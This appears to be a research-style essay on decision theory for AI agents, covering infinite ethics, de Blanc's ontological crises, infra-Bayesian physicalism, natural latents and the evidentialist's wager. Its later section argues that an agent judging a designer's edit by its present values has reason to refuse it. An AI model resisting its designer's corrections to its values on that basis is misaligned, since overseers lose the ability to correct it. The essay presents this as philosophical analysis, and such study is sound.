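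Ignoring everything outside the light cone by decree would clearly be wrong if faster-than-light influence turned out to be likely, since an agent's actions could then harm people there. This obvious patch also might not work, because in some cosmological models, such as a steady-state universe, an agent could influence infinitely many places without exceeding the speed of light.

The same objections apply to the designer who wants to cut some of the agent's values to keep its sums finite. Deleting the colony from those values removes one source of infinite value but leaves any infinite value that the agent might conceivably cause. The designer would have to delete that too, though it isn't causally idle.

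### Acting together with one's copies

Bostrom's "class action" approach instead enlarges what the agent counts as its act. In one version, the agent evaluates what would happen if all its copies throughout the universe acted as it does, treating them as a single scattered agent. Bostrom pairs this with a rule that ranks worlds by their density of value, roughly the value per unit of space over larger and larger regions. Suppose there is one copy at every thousandth place and each can raise the value of its surroundings by 2. The density rises by 0.002 if all of them act but doesn't change if only one does.

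In Bostrom's example, somebody decides whether to save a drowning child. Under evidential decision theory, saving the child is evidence that infinitely many copies are saving children in similar circumstances, so the expected density of value is higher. A causal decision theorist can't argue this way, but Bostrom thinks they could adopt the rule as a moral principle, as some people adopt rule consequentialism. For exact copies with the same input, functional decision theory gives the result directly.

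The rule also makes far-fetched possibilities less distracting. An agent that gives infinite value absolute priority might neglect a drowning child for a minute chance that its descendants will learn to create infinitely many people. With class action, saving the child already has infinite value, and the link to that value is far stronger. This works only if the agent disregards possibilities involving still larger infinities, which would otherwise dominate its decisions in the same way. But disregarding possibilities can also lead to bad decisions. Bostrom imagines a research council that ignores infinite worlds and so turns down the stronger of two physics proposals, which explores a theory implying that the world is infinite.

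Bostrom finds the causal domain rule "more or less redundant" when added to class action. Each copy causes only finite changes, but there are infinitely many copies, so the total is still infinite. The rule also doesn't change which infinite possibilities are most likely, since these already involve many people doing ordinary things.

His restriction keeps whatever any member of the class can cause, so it excludes storms over the colony but not the colony's grain. This is safe for an FDT agent with separable values, because nothing excluded depends on the agent's decision. The designer's edit keeps only what one member can cause, so it excludes the copies' effects, which were the reason to act as a class. The edited agent avoids paralysis in ordinary cases, but only because it has stopped caring about nearly everything its decision affects.

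### Comparing one infinite difference with another

Carlsmith's simpler answer to Bostrom's original problem is to maximise the welfare one adds and disregard the total (in his phrase, "size of drop, not size of bucket"). This resembles the Sum of Differences principle that Tarsney and Wilkinson discuss, and it gives the causal decision maker the benefit of the causal domain rule without deleting any values.

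It helps an evidential or functional agent much less. Carlsmith points out that if infinitely many people resemble the agent closely enough, every donation it makes corresponds to infinitely many donations, and every papercut to infinitely many papercuts. Comparing two acts then involves infinite amounts on both sides. Some cases remain easy, such as when every copy can save a life by accepting a papercut. The agent can compare the two acts at each place and see that saving the life is better everywhere, which is the infinite version of the earlier cancellation.

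Cases where the copies' circumstances differ are harder. Suppose that, in the earlier example with unmarked maps, there are infinitely many places like home and infinitely many like the colony. Building is better in that example if more than 5/7 of the copies are in places like home. We can list the copies by alternating between the two kinds of place, which makes the fraction 1/2, or list six from places like home for every one from places like the colony, which makes it 6/7. Both lists eventually include every copy exactly once. Without a preferred order, there is no fact about what fraction of the copies are in places like home.

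The pruned agent faces this difficulty too. If it values whatever region it is in, it needs a credence about which kind of region that is, and it would naturally base that credence on the same missing fraction. It avoids the difficulty only if the designer specifies which region it values, and doing so lowered the total in the earlier example.

Ranking worlds by density supplies the order by counting outwards through space. The drawback, as Bostrom says, is that rearranging people can make a world better or worse even if nobody's life changes. Carlsmith explains why some such drawback is hard to avoid. Suppose two worlds contain the same people. In the first, every fourth person has a good life and the rest have poor ones. In the second, every second person has a good life, including everyone who had one in the first. The second world seems better, since infinitely many people gain and nobody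 loses. But each world contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many poor ones, so we can pair each person in one world with an equally well-off person in the other, leaving nobody out. If it doesn't matter who has which life, the worlds are equally good. Carlsmith reports that most people who face this conflict give up the principle that it doesn't matter who has which life.

Density is consistent with them here, since it rises from 1/4 to 1/2, but it can violate the first principle too. Suppose the agent's copies are at places 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on along a line. If each raises the value of its own place by 1, infinitely many places improve and none gets worse. But only 11 of the first 1,024 places improve, and 21 of the first 1,048,576, so the density doesn't change. Bostrom's proposal works when the copies are spread roughly evenly, but here they get farther and farther apart.

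These difficulties may also affect a causal decision maker who isn't quite certain of CDT. Carlsmith notes that somebody with even modest credence in a theory like EDT, and in an infinite universe, already faces choices with infinite stakes. If they weigh theories by their probability and by the stakes each assigns, a small credence in EDT could outweigh everything CDT recommends. They could prevent this by no longer valuing distant regions, but they could also prevent it without changing their values, by refusing to weigh the theories' stakes against each other.

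## What is lost when utility is carried into a new world model

In the cases so far, a designer deletes the colony from the agent's values on purpose. The agent can also stop valuing the colony by accident. Its utility function is defined in terms of its current world model, which a capable agent will sometimes replace with a better one. If the new model uses different terms, the agent has to restate its values in those terms before it can act on them. It could easily mistranslate a distinction that has never affected anything it could do or see.

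### Translating a goal between two models

De Blanc (2011) set out to solve this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He uses "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment, including the states that the model distinguishes. He imagines an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it can no longer tell which states satisfy the goal.

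One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, for which the readings are only a proxy. Such a utility function would also exclude the colony from the start, since no reading depends on how the colony fares.

His own method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "move left". The model then enters a new state, with probabilities that depend on the motor symbol and the previous state. The new state determines the probability of each sensor reading. The matrix Tˣ holds the transition probabilities for motor symbol x, and the matrix A holds the reading probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

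De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent can then value a new state at the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. To find φ, he pairs it with a map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and tests how well each model can stand in for the other. Suppose we translate a new state into old ones, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. This gives φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model's readings for the translated state, A₀φ, should also be close to A₁. The same should hold in reverse. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which is zero when a prediction matches the true distribution and grows as the prediction gets worse. He then chooses the two maps that minimise

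Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where each sum runs over the motor symbols. The names of the states play no part, because he wants the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points. The best result matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and each cell next to an end with its old counterpart. The middle cell is matched with each of the two old inner cells with a probability of about one half. The translated goal assigns 1 to the new right end and 0 to every other cell, as one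 would hope. If the agent had instead valued the four cells at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the new cells would be worth 1, 2, about 2.5, 3 and 4.

The right end is easy to translate because both the agent's sensors and its actions identify it. The method could distinguish the two ends even if the agent were blind, because under a map that swapped them, "move right" would take the agent left.

### A bit that nothing responds to

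The colony has no such protection. The following example extends de Blanc's corridor by adding to every state a bit that is 1 if the colony thrives and 0 if it starves. Neither the example nor its analysis comes from his paper. The old model now has eight states and the new one has ten. The bit never changes, whatever the agent does, and no sensor responds to it. The agent values a thriving colony at 40 and a starving one at 0, in addition to the value of its own position.

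Let W be the operation that exchanges the two values of the bit in every cell. If the agent moves right from cell 2 while the colony thrives, it arrives in cell 3 with the colony thriving. After the exchange, this becomes a move from cell 2 to cell 3 while the colony starves, which the model also allows with the same probability. The same is true of every cell and action, and the readings ignore the bit altogether, so

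W T₀ˣ W = T₀ˣ and A₀W = A₀

Suppose we replace φ with Wφ and φ⁻¹ with φ⁻¹W in any pair of maps the search might find. The predicted transitions become φ⁻¹W T₀ˣ Wφ, which equals φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, and the predicted readings become A₀Wφ, which equals A₀φ. The two terms that run in the other direction are also unchanged, because W reorders the states in the same way on both sides of the comparison. Every translation therefore has an inverted counterpart with the same score. If one assigns 40 to a thriving colony and 0 to a starving one, the other does the reverse, and a search from random starting points is equally likely to find either.

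A map that sent each value of the bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability would score worse than either of the twin maps, so the method won't choose it as a compromise. It scores worse because it implies that the bit's next value is independent of its current one, whereas in both models the bit keeps its value at every step.

An agent might break the tie by also comparing the probability each model gives to a thriving colony. If both give 70%, the inverted map fits badly because it turns the new model's 70% into 30%. But if the new model gives only 40%, the inverted map turns this into 60%, which is closer to the old 70%, so the agent would reverse its values because it had received bad news. It is safer to remember which variable in the new model came from which variable in the old one, but an agent can do this only if it revises its model piece by piece, not if it learns a new one from scratch.

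The example is also artificially simple. Suppose a thriving colony sometimes fails but a starving one never recovers. Swapping the two values would then make the transitions wrong, which would break the tie. A detailed model of a real colony would contain many such asymmetries, so this method can invert a distinction only if it is both symmetrical and idle.

### Methods that merge states

Other methods simplify a model by merging states that lead to the same predictions. A bisimulation quotient merges two states if they give the same readings and each action leads from both to the same merged states with the same probabilities. (De Blanc also draws on bisimulation, but to compare two models rather than to merge states.) Methods based on minimal predictive states reach a similar result by grouping histories after which the agent would predict the same future readings, whatever actions it then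 took.

Either method reduces the ten-state corridor to five states, one for each cell, and deletes the bit. The states merge even if the colony is asymmetric, for example if thriving colonies sometimes fail and starving ones never recover, because the readings are the same in both cases.

A merged state can have only one utility. If the agent averages over the bit with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the colony adds 28 to the utility of every state. The result differs from the designer's edit only by that constant.

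In reinforcement learning, the usual definition of bisimulation also requires merged states to have the same reward. This requirement would preserve the bit in the old model, where its two values differ by 40 in utility, but it can't do so in the new model, because the new states have no utilities until the agent has translated them.

### What each error costs

Neither error changes the choices of a CDT agent with separable utility. At a 70% chance of thriving, the colony adds an expected 28 to every action under the correct translation and 12 under the inverted one, so the baseline theorem applies. The designer therefore cannot detect either error from the agent's behaviour.

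The errors can lead to large losses for an FDT agent whose exact copy rules the colony. In the earlier choice between saving and spending grain, the colony has a 90% chance of thriving if the ruler saves and a 40% chance if it spends. Suppose that at home, spending is better by 2 in some years and saving is better by 2 in others.

| Translation | Colony's contribution to saving over spending | Spending better at home | Saving better at home |
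|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +20 | Saves, by 18 | Saves, by 22 |
| Merged | 0 | Spends, by 2 | Saves, by 2 |
| Inverted | −20 | Spends, by 22 | Spends, by 18 |

An agent that has merged the states neglects the colony, but this neglect matters only when spending is better at home. An agent with the inverted translation spends even when saving is better at home, giving up 2 to make the colony more likely to starve.

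The table assumes that the agent and the ruler make the same error. If each machine runs its own random search, one may invert the bit while the other translates it correctly. They would then no longer be exact copies, and the mismatch could also end the logical correlation between them.

### Putting the tie into the model

De Blanc's method can recover the right translation if the models include the tie. Suppose that in both models the bit responds to the output of the agent's decision function, with a 90% chance of thriving after "save" and a 40% chance after "spend". The correct map reproduces these figures exactly. The inverted map predicts 10% and 60%, a mismatch of about 2.5 bits for "save" and 0.1 for "spend" in every state. Because the inverted map turns a chance p into 1 − p, it fits only if both chances are one half. Any difference between the two chances therefore rules it out.

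This works only if the matrices follow the logical-causal graph, so that they describe the effects of the decision function's output as well as those of the agent's physical movements.

The repair also identifies thriving by its relation to the agent's choice, so it can fail if the agent was wrong about that relation. Suppose the new model shows that stored grain spreads disease, and that the colony has a 40% chance of thriving if the ruler saves and a 90% chance if it spends. The correct map now has a mismatch of about 1.9 bits in each direction and the inverted map about 0.8, so the method picks the inverted map. The agent then keeps saving and values the starvation that saving tends to cause.

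Including the tie doesn't help the merging methods. The readings still don't depend on the bit, so both methods delete the bit even when the agent's output controls it.

### Why sensor data cannot supply the tie

An agent can't learn about the tie from sensor data alone. Suppose it compares the hypothesis that the colony's welfare depends on the agent's output through the copy with the hypothesis that it doesn't. Nothing from the colony ever reaches the agent, so both hypotheses give the same probability to every sequence of readings, whatever the agent does. By Bayes' rule, the readings leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged. Experiments don't help, because however long the agent alternated between saving and spending, it would never see any effect of the ruler's choices.

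A milder version of the problem arises even for variables that the agent can observe. *General agents contain world models* (2025) points out that the probabilities of moving from one state to another don't always reveal whether one variable influences another at the same time step. An agent can generalise to new tasks without knowing this, but an FDT agent's choice can depend on a relation between two simultaneous decisions.

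The agent therefore has to learn about the logical correlation partly by reasoning. Local observations can support a physical theory in which copies of the agent exist beyond the horizon, but they can't settle the earlier dispute about which systems compute the same function.

### Defining utility over computations

An agent would not have to translate its utility function if the function already covered every model the agent might adopt. *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes such a design, in which the utility function ranges over the execution histories of all the programs the universe might turn out to be. New physical evidence can change which of these programs the agent's choice affects, but it doesn't change the utility function. De Blanc similarly suggests that a programmer could specify utility for one model and have it translated to all the others before switching the agent on.

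The designer then has to say which features of each program count as a thriving colony. Dai says that faithfully translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs is a major open problem. It is hardest if the agent has preferences about every mathematical structure, as he recommends for a general theory.

The design does preserve the logical correlation between the agent and the ruler. A program for a world containing both calls the agent's algorithm in two places, and the result of the second call affects the colony's harvest. An agent that inspects the program can find the second call even though no sensor reading reflects it.

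In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) also place value on computations, but they try to determine which computations the physical world runs. Each of their agent's hypotheses combines beliefs about the outputs of programs with beliefs about physical states, and different hypotheses can use different sets of physical states. They considered giving each hypothesis a map back to the terms in which the agent's values are defined, much like de Blanc's φ. One objection is that such a map makes bizarre hypotheses too simple. For example, once a hypothesis includes a definition of paperclips, adding a law that doubles a physical constant if all the paperclips are red makes it only slightly more complex.

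Their test for whether the world runs a program depends, roughly, on how much physical events vary with the program's output. Suppose a program can return one of two outputs, the agent is completely uncertain which, and each output leads to a different probability distribution over physical states. The probability that the world isn't running the program is then at most 1 − t, where t is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If a hypothesis described only whether the colony thrives, with probability 90% under one output and 40% under the other, t would be 0.5, and the probability that the world isn't running the agent's program could be as high as 0.5. If the hypothesis also described the ruler's choice, which always matches the program's output, t would be 1 and the program would certainly be running. The test can therefore detect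 computations in a detailed physical model that it would miss in a coarser one.

The theory can also handle values about unobserved things. The designer specifies a program that computes how the unobserved states change, and a history of these states counts if the world runs the relevant computations. In one version, the agent doesn't appear in this program at all and influences the outcome only through logical ties between the program and its own. The agent could value the colony's welfare in this way, and that value would survive a change of physics, provided the new physics still ran the same computations. Distance makes no difference because, in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whether something exists depends on whether a particular computation runs anywhere in the universe.

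The designer still has to choose the definitions. Kosoy and Appel note that a definition of diamond based on classical physics and one based on quantum mechanics might agree in our universe but disagree in others, and they don't think either is the right one.

The theory also restricts what the agent can value. Under its monotonicity principle, running more computations can never make the world worse. The destruction of everything is therefore the worst possible outcome, and adding a causally disconnected world can never be bad on balance. The theory cannot represent a preference for an empty planet over a starving colony. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that humans seem to have such preferences, and are unsure whether to revise the theory or accept the consequence.

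In updateless decision theory, an agent's policy can matter through any copy of the agent, including one that remembers events that never happened. Kosoy and Appel instead count the agent's choice after a given history only if the world has also run the agent's program at every earlier stage of that history. Otherwise, they argue, the agent could not trust its memory enough to learn. A ruler with the agent's real memories would still count under this rule, but one with invented memories might not.

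### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a hidden variable, or latent, is guaranteed to survive translation between agents. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to a pair of observables but may explain them with different latents. The observables must be independent once either agent's latent is known. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, exactly when each observable on its own determines hers. The condition is necessary because Bob could use either observable as his latent. They call a latent that meets both requirements natural, and a version of the theorem holds when the requirements are met only approximately. Temperature is an example, since measurements of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium give nearly the same temperature,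 and the parts are almost independent once the temperature is known.

We can treat the old model as Alice's and the new one as Bob's, with earlier and later sensor readings as the observables. No reading determines the hidden bit, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new model will contain it. The new model may still happen to include it, but the agent can't count on that.

The result is different if the observables can be states of the whole world. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a system in which one component stays the same over a long period while the rest becomes effectively random. The constant component is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. The colony's bit never changes, so it would also qualify as a natural latent and would be preserved in the translation. But this assumes that both models already assign the same probabilities to states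 that include the colony, and the translation was meant to establish what the new model implies about the colony in the old model's terms.

If we take the two observables to be the agent's choice and the ruler's choice, the output of their shared decision function is a natural latent when the ruler is an exact copy of the agent, because either choice reveals it. If the ruler's choice differs from the output 1% of the time and the two outputs are equally likely, the ruler's choice leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the output. The colony's welfare doesn't qualify, because the agent's choice leaves it uncertain. As long as both models link the two choices in the same way, an agent could therefore be assured that its new model represents the shared decision, but not that it represents what the decision does to the colony.

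## Whether an agent should give up the idle part of its values

An agent mistranslates its concern for the colony by accident, but it accepts the designer's edit by choice, and that choice may be a bad one. The examples so far show that the edit can change what some agents do, but they do not establish the obligation claim, that a rational agent must refuse the edit.

### The argument for keeping them

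The argument for the obligation claim has four premises:

1. The agent values what happens in the colony.
2. Its choices are tied to choices there.
3. The tie can change which option is best.
4. The agent should judge a change to its values by the values it has now.

If all four are true, deleting the colony from the utility function is a loss by the agent's own standards, so the agent should refuse unless it gets something better in return.

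Decision theory can't supply the premise that the agent values the colony. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2020) observe that a decision theory does not prescribe values, but tells an agent how to act on the values and beliefs it already has. An agent that never cared about the colony can therefore accept FDT, believe that its exact copy rules there, and still spend its grain for a local gain of 2 without making an error. Anyone who thinks it should care about distant people needs an ethical argument. A reply under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* similarly holds that if an agent's weights on possible worlds are degrees of caring, rationality plays no part in choosing them and they are a question for moral philosophy.

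Indifference can still rest on a mistake. One commenter on the post *Where do selfish values come from?* wonders whether people really have selfish values, or act on an unspoken false assumption that other people's experiences are less real than their own. An agent that neglects the colony could be making a factual mistake if it doubts that the colonists exist, but not if it knows they exist and doesn't care.

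The premise about the tie depends on the earlier disputes over which reasoners count as computing the same function. It holds for an exact copy under FDT, is doubtful for a ruler who only thinks similarly, and is false under CDT. The premise that the tie can change the best option is easier to satisfy, because deletion is permanent and affects every later decision. The distant part may cancel out or be too small to matter in any one decision, but the agent needs only a reasonable chance that one of them will meet all the conditions in the earlier checklist.

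The agent has to judge the edit by its present values, because it has no others until the edit happens. After the edit, it will find that it lost nothing it cares about, but that can't justify the edit, because it would find the same after an edit that left it caring only about the number of its granaries.

The argument therefore gives an agent that already values the colony a reason to keep valuing it. This reason is weaker than an obligation, because a large enough benefit could outweigh it and it doesn't apply to agents that don't already value the colony.

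### Caring only about oneself or one's own region

An agent might care only about itself, or only about its own region. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai looks for ways to build a selfish agent and finds three:

- The agent's utility function can cover only its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, works this way.
- The agent can have a fixed utility function over the whole world that includes a detailed description of the agent.
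- The agent can start out caring about everyone and then, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

An agent of the last kind continually gives up the idle parts of its values. When the ruler has the same inputs as the agent, the agent still cares about the ruler, but no longer about the colonists, whose inputs differ. Once the agent reads a weather report that the ruler hasn't seen, it stops caring about the ruler too.

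According to Dai, only the agent with a fixed utility function is reflectively consistent, meaning that it doesn't want to change how it decides. The other two agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although before the toss they would have wanted to be agents that pay. Commenters dispute whether the problem makes sense for AIXI, which is uncomputable and so can't find itself in any of the computable worlds it considers.

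A reply in the same discussion gives an example that doesn't need a predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the copies will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist expects to be either copy with equal probability, so it values the options at 0.5 and 1 and hopes the chooser will pick the second. But the chooser, if still an egoist, values them at 1 and 0 and picks the first. The egoist would therefore like to become some other kind of agent before being copied.

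Whether values tied to a region are stable depends on how the designer writes them. If the utility function names the region, it is a fixed function of complete outcomes, and an updateless agent has no more reason to change it than to change any other utility function. If it refers to "whatever region I am in", the agent has the same problem as an egoist. Before it knows its location, it would approve of giving up 1 unit in its own region for 2 in the other, but it would change its mind once it learned where it was.

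One commenter objects that a selfish agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because it can point to itself instead. Similarly, a file position stored in a computer's memory refers to whatever data that computer holds there, so the same number refers to different data on another machine. But if the designer copies an agent that points to itself, the two copies will want different things even though their programs are identical.

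Another commenter, writing under Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), argues that it is irrational not to care about one's copies. The commenter compares selfishness among copies to the kind of impatience that makes people abandon their own plans. In both cases, versions of one person disagree, and a rational person would settle the disagreement by a sort of internal negotiation. The commenter says it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies.

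This argument is persuasive when the agent is about to be copied, since it might turn out to be either copy. It is less persuasive when the ruler's program arose independently, because the agent was never uncertain whether it would be the ruler. The agent could treat this as uncertain by adopting an updateless standpoint, but whether it should is part of the dispute. The commitment would also cover only the copy, so an agent that cares about the ruler's pleasure might still be indifferent to the colonists.

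Dai thinks an AI whose selfish values change with each observation would give itself a fixed utility function that favours whoever it favours now. A human might instead regard the changes as mistakes and return to earlier values, and someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish at all. Dai also considers keeping the inconsistent way of deciding, because people might value having a decision theory that isn't too alien, but he reaches no conclusion.

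The agent faces the same choice after the designer's edit. Freezing its values leaves the colony out of them for good, and rewinding them puts it back. The edited agent would choose to freeze, since putting the colony back does not serve its current values. If the edit was a mistake, somebody else will probably have to correct it.

### Pruning as a choice

An agent can judge the edit by its expected utility, like any other option. In the earlier choice, spending the grain is worth 5 at home, saving it is worth 3, and a thriving colony is worth 40. If the agent and the ruler are exact copies and both keep their values, both save, the colony has a 90% chance of thriving, and the expected total is 3 + 36 = 39. If both prune, both spend, the chance falls to 40%, and the expected total is 5 + 16 = 21. An FDT agent whose ruler has received the same proposal therefore loses 18 in expected utility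 by accepting it.

This loss comes entirely from the ruler's pruning. If the agent pruned while the ruler kept its values and went on saving, the total would be 5 + 36 = 41, which is 2 more than before. If the ruler prunes with probability q given that the agent does, the expected total is 41 − 20q, so accepting the edit is a loss whenever q is above 10%.

A CDT agent loses nothing from the edit, because it would have spent the grain anyway. But to someone who accepts CDT, making the edit to an FDT agent looks like an improvement, because the colony's prospects are the same either way and the agent stops giving up 2 units a year for no causal effect. By the standards of CDT, the designer's original complaint that the agent was spending effort on a place it couldn't affect was correct.

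A CDT agent's idle values are unlikely to last, because the agent is indifferent to losing them and would delete them to save even a little memory. Abram Demski's *Understanding Trust* studies which properties of an agent persist when it can modify itself, and sketches results for several versions of UDT. Demski is concerned with safety, since a designer who gives a system a desirable property also has to make sure that the system won't later have a motive to remove it. By that standard, a concern for distant places is more robust in an FDT agent that believes it has copies there than in a CDT agent.

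### What a causal agent would build as its successor

A CDT agent that can write its own successor will not always write another CDT agent. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes what it writes when it expects the successor to face the two-box problem. If the predictor will examine the successor, writing a program that leaves the $1,000 causes the predictor to fill the other box, so the agent writes that program. If the predictor instead examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write, the agent cannot causally affect the prediction, so it writes a successor that takes both boxes.

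The successor thus acts as if it controls whatever is both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. Any successors it writes will use the same moment as the cutoff.

A CDT agent's choice of successor has no causal effect on a ruler whose program arose independently. The agent compares possible successors by what building each one would cause. Building one that saves grain for the colony's sake gives a local value of 3, building one that spends it gives 5, and the colony does equally well in both cases, so the agent builds the one that spends. This holds even if the ruler decides a thousand years after the agent writes the successor, because nothing sent from the agent's region can reach the ruler.

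The situation is different if the CDT agent founds the colony itself, putting one copy of its successor in charge at home and sending another to govern a colony that will later cross the horizon. Both copies run the program the agent writes, so writing one that saves causes both to save. The agent therefore has a reason to build a successor that takes the correlation between the copies into account.

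If a CDT agent has to choose an FDT successor for some other reason, it has a motive to make the designer's edit. An FDT successor that still valued the independent colony would give up 2 a year to help it, and the CDT agent would consider that a waste.

A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* shows how awkward this can be for human designers. Two people each build an AI. The AIs face problems like counterfactual mugging, then play a single prisoner's dilemma against each other with their source code hidden, and each builder receives their AI's total score. If the builders would themselves defect in a prisoner's dilemma, they should apparently write AIs that do well in the earlier problems but make an exception for the last one. A follow-up suggests a rule without exceptions, under which the AI does whatever its creator would have wanted. The AI works out what its creator would have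 written if they had had enough time to choose the best response to every possible input. An AI following this rule pays in counterfactual mugging, but in the prisoner's dilemma it only follows its builder's view. If a causal decision theorist built such an AI, it would neglect the independent colony for the same reason its builder would.

### Being unsure which theory is correct

Many people who think about these theories are unsure which is right. Suppose that keeping the colony in the utility function takes memory and computation worth k, and that deleting it loses v if FDT is correct and nothing if CDT is. An agent with credence c in FDT expects to lose k by keeping the colony and c · v by deleting it, so it should keep the colony if c is above k/v. With k = 0.9 and the earlier loss of v = 18, the threshold is 5%.

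This formula assumes that the agent will find out which theory is correct before it has to act. If it learns that FDT is right, it saves and gains 18. If it learns that CDT is right, it spends and has wasted only the 0.9. An agent that must act while still uncertain also risks 2 units of local value by saving, so keeping the value and acting on it is better than pruning only if

18c − 2(1 − c) − 0.9 > 0

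The threshold is then 14.5%. Between 5% and 14.5%, the agent should keep the value only if deleting it would give up a good enough chance of learning more, or of later facing a decision where more is at stake for the colony.

MacAskill and colleagues use a similar idea to argue that uncertainty about decision theory should affect what people do. They imagine somebody with ten lives at stake on one theory and one life on the other, who can pay $5 for a book from the distant future that conclusively settles which theory is right. According to both EDT and CDT, buying the book and then acting is worse than just taking the act that the theory recommends. So if people ought simply to follow the correct theory, nobody ought to buy the book, but refusing to spend $5 here seems reckless.

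Their Empty Box case is even closer to pruning. One box is certainly empty, and the other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor with 99% accuracy expected the agent to take only that box. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference under CDT, but under EDT it lowers expected winnings by $980,000. Even someone with 90% credence in CDT therefore seems to have good reason to leave the empty box. Likewise, if keeping an idle value has no downside, someone who is nearly sure of CDT has good reason to keep it, because they might lose a good deal by deleting it.

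### The evidentialist's wager

The wager extends this reasoning to cases where the act EDT recommends is worse under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues start from an example in which box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor who is right 99% of the time expected the agent to take only box B. Taking both boxes saves one more life under CDT, while taking only box B saves an expected 8.8 more under EDT.

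With 1% credence in EDT, the stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times larger to justify taking one box. But other people may face similar problems and reason in a similar way, and under EDT an altruist also counts the lives those people save. If taking one box raises the probability that each of them does the same by 1%, 1,025 such people are enough. MacAskill and colleagues think there could be many more, since by one estimate the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ future lives. In an infinite universe, on one way of comparing infinite worlds, any credence in EDT above zero would be enough. They conclude that an altruist should usually act as EDT recommends, even if the altruist thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

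They say the argument also works for FDT, because FDT also departs from CDT by counting non-causal ties. That is right if the agent has enough copies, but their figure of 1,025 doesn't apply to FDT, because a 1% correlation with a stranger counts under EDT, while under FDT the stranger might be a different node and count for nothing.

The wager also depends on altruism, because other agents' results raise the stakes only for an agent that values those results. Copies beyond the horizon don't raise the stakes for an agent that has already accepted the designer's edit, though that agent might still care about the future inhabitants of its own region. The wager is therefore a reason against the edit only until the edit is made.

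To compare the stakes, we need to put CDT and EDT on one scale. This is notoriously hard for moral theories, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that it is easier for CDT and EDT. Both take the agent's values as given, so the agent can use a single value function for both.

They consider the objection that this unfairly favours EDT. A similar problem arises when comparing total and average utilitarianism. If we set the scale so that the two theories agree about a world with one inhabitant, then giving a unit of welfare to each of n people matters n times as much on the total view as on the average view, so the total view nearly always determines the decision.

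They answer with a case in which the scale favours CDT. An agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first holds $10,000 for charity, and the second holds $20,000 if a predictor expected the agent to leave the first. The agent's evil twin faces the same choice with half the money, and gives everything to a cause that exactly undoes the charity's work. The options differ by $10,000 under CDT. Under EDT they would differ by $9,600 without the twin, but the twin's matching choice halves this to $4,800.

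This answers the objection that the scale favours EDT by construction. But MacAskill and colleagues admit that such cases are rare, and with enough correlated agents the stakes will nearly always be higher under EDT. Anyone who finds that suspicious has more reason to question the correlations than the scale, since the theories share a value function.

A more serious problem is the regress. An agent that is unsure between EDT and CDT needs a further theory of how to act on that uncertainty, and it should presumably be unsure about that theory too. One option is to follow whichever decision theory the agent finds most probable, and an agent that did this would ignore the wager. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They argue only that if an agent should hedge between decision theories, an altruist should usually follow EDT.

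One could also refuse the wager because it lets a tiny credence dominate everything else. Philosophers call it fanatical to prefer a tiny chance of enormous value to a guaranteed modest amount. But Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, argues that anyone who avoids fanaticism must let their ranking of options depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including events in ancient Egypt. If he is right, refusing the wager for this reason would not let someone stop thinking about distant regions, because they would need information about unreachable places even if they were certain of CDT.

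### Practical reasons for pruning

Real agents have limited computing power, and modelling distant civilisations takes a lot of it. This is a good reason not to model them before every decision, but it doesn't require any change of values. An agent that follows Dai's rule can leave out of its calculations whatever is logically independent of its present choice and still care about it. It can also start with a rough upper limit on how much a tie could matter. If no plausible tie could shift the colony's prospects by more than 1 unit of value and the local options differ by 2, the agent can choose the better local option without further modelling. Checking the limit also takes computation, so an agent that makes millions of small decisions might sensibly check only the kinds of decision in which a tie could matter.

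The estimates may also be too poor to use. Dai points out in a 2023 list of open problems that UDT assumes an agent has access to its own source code and can therefore treat the correlation as a well-defined mathematical question. Humans have no such access, though a commenter suggests that they may have an unconscious equivalent, an intuitive sense of what kind of mind counts as "you". Nobody can check that sense against rulers beyond the horizon.

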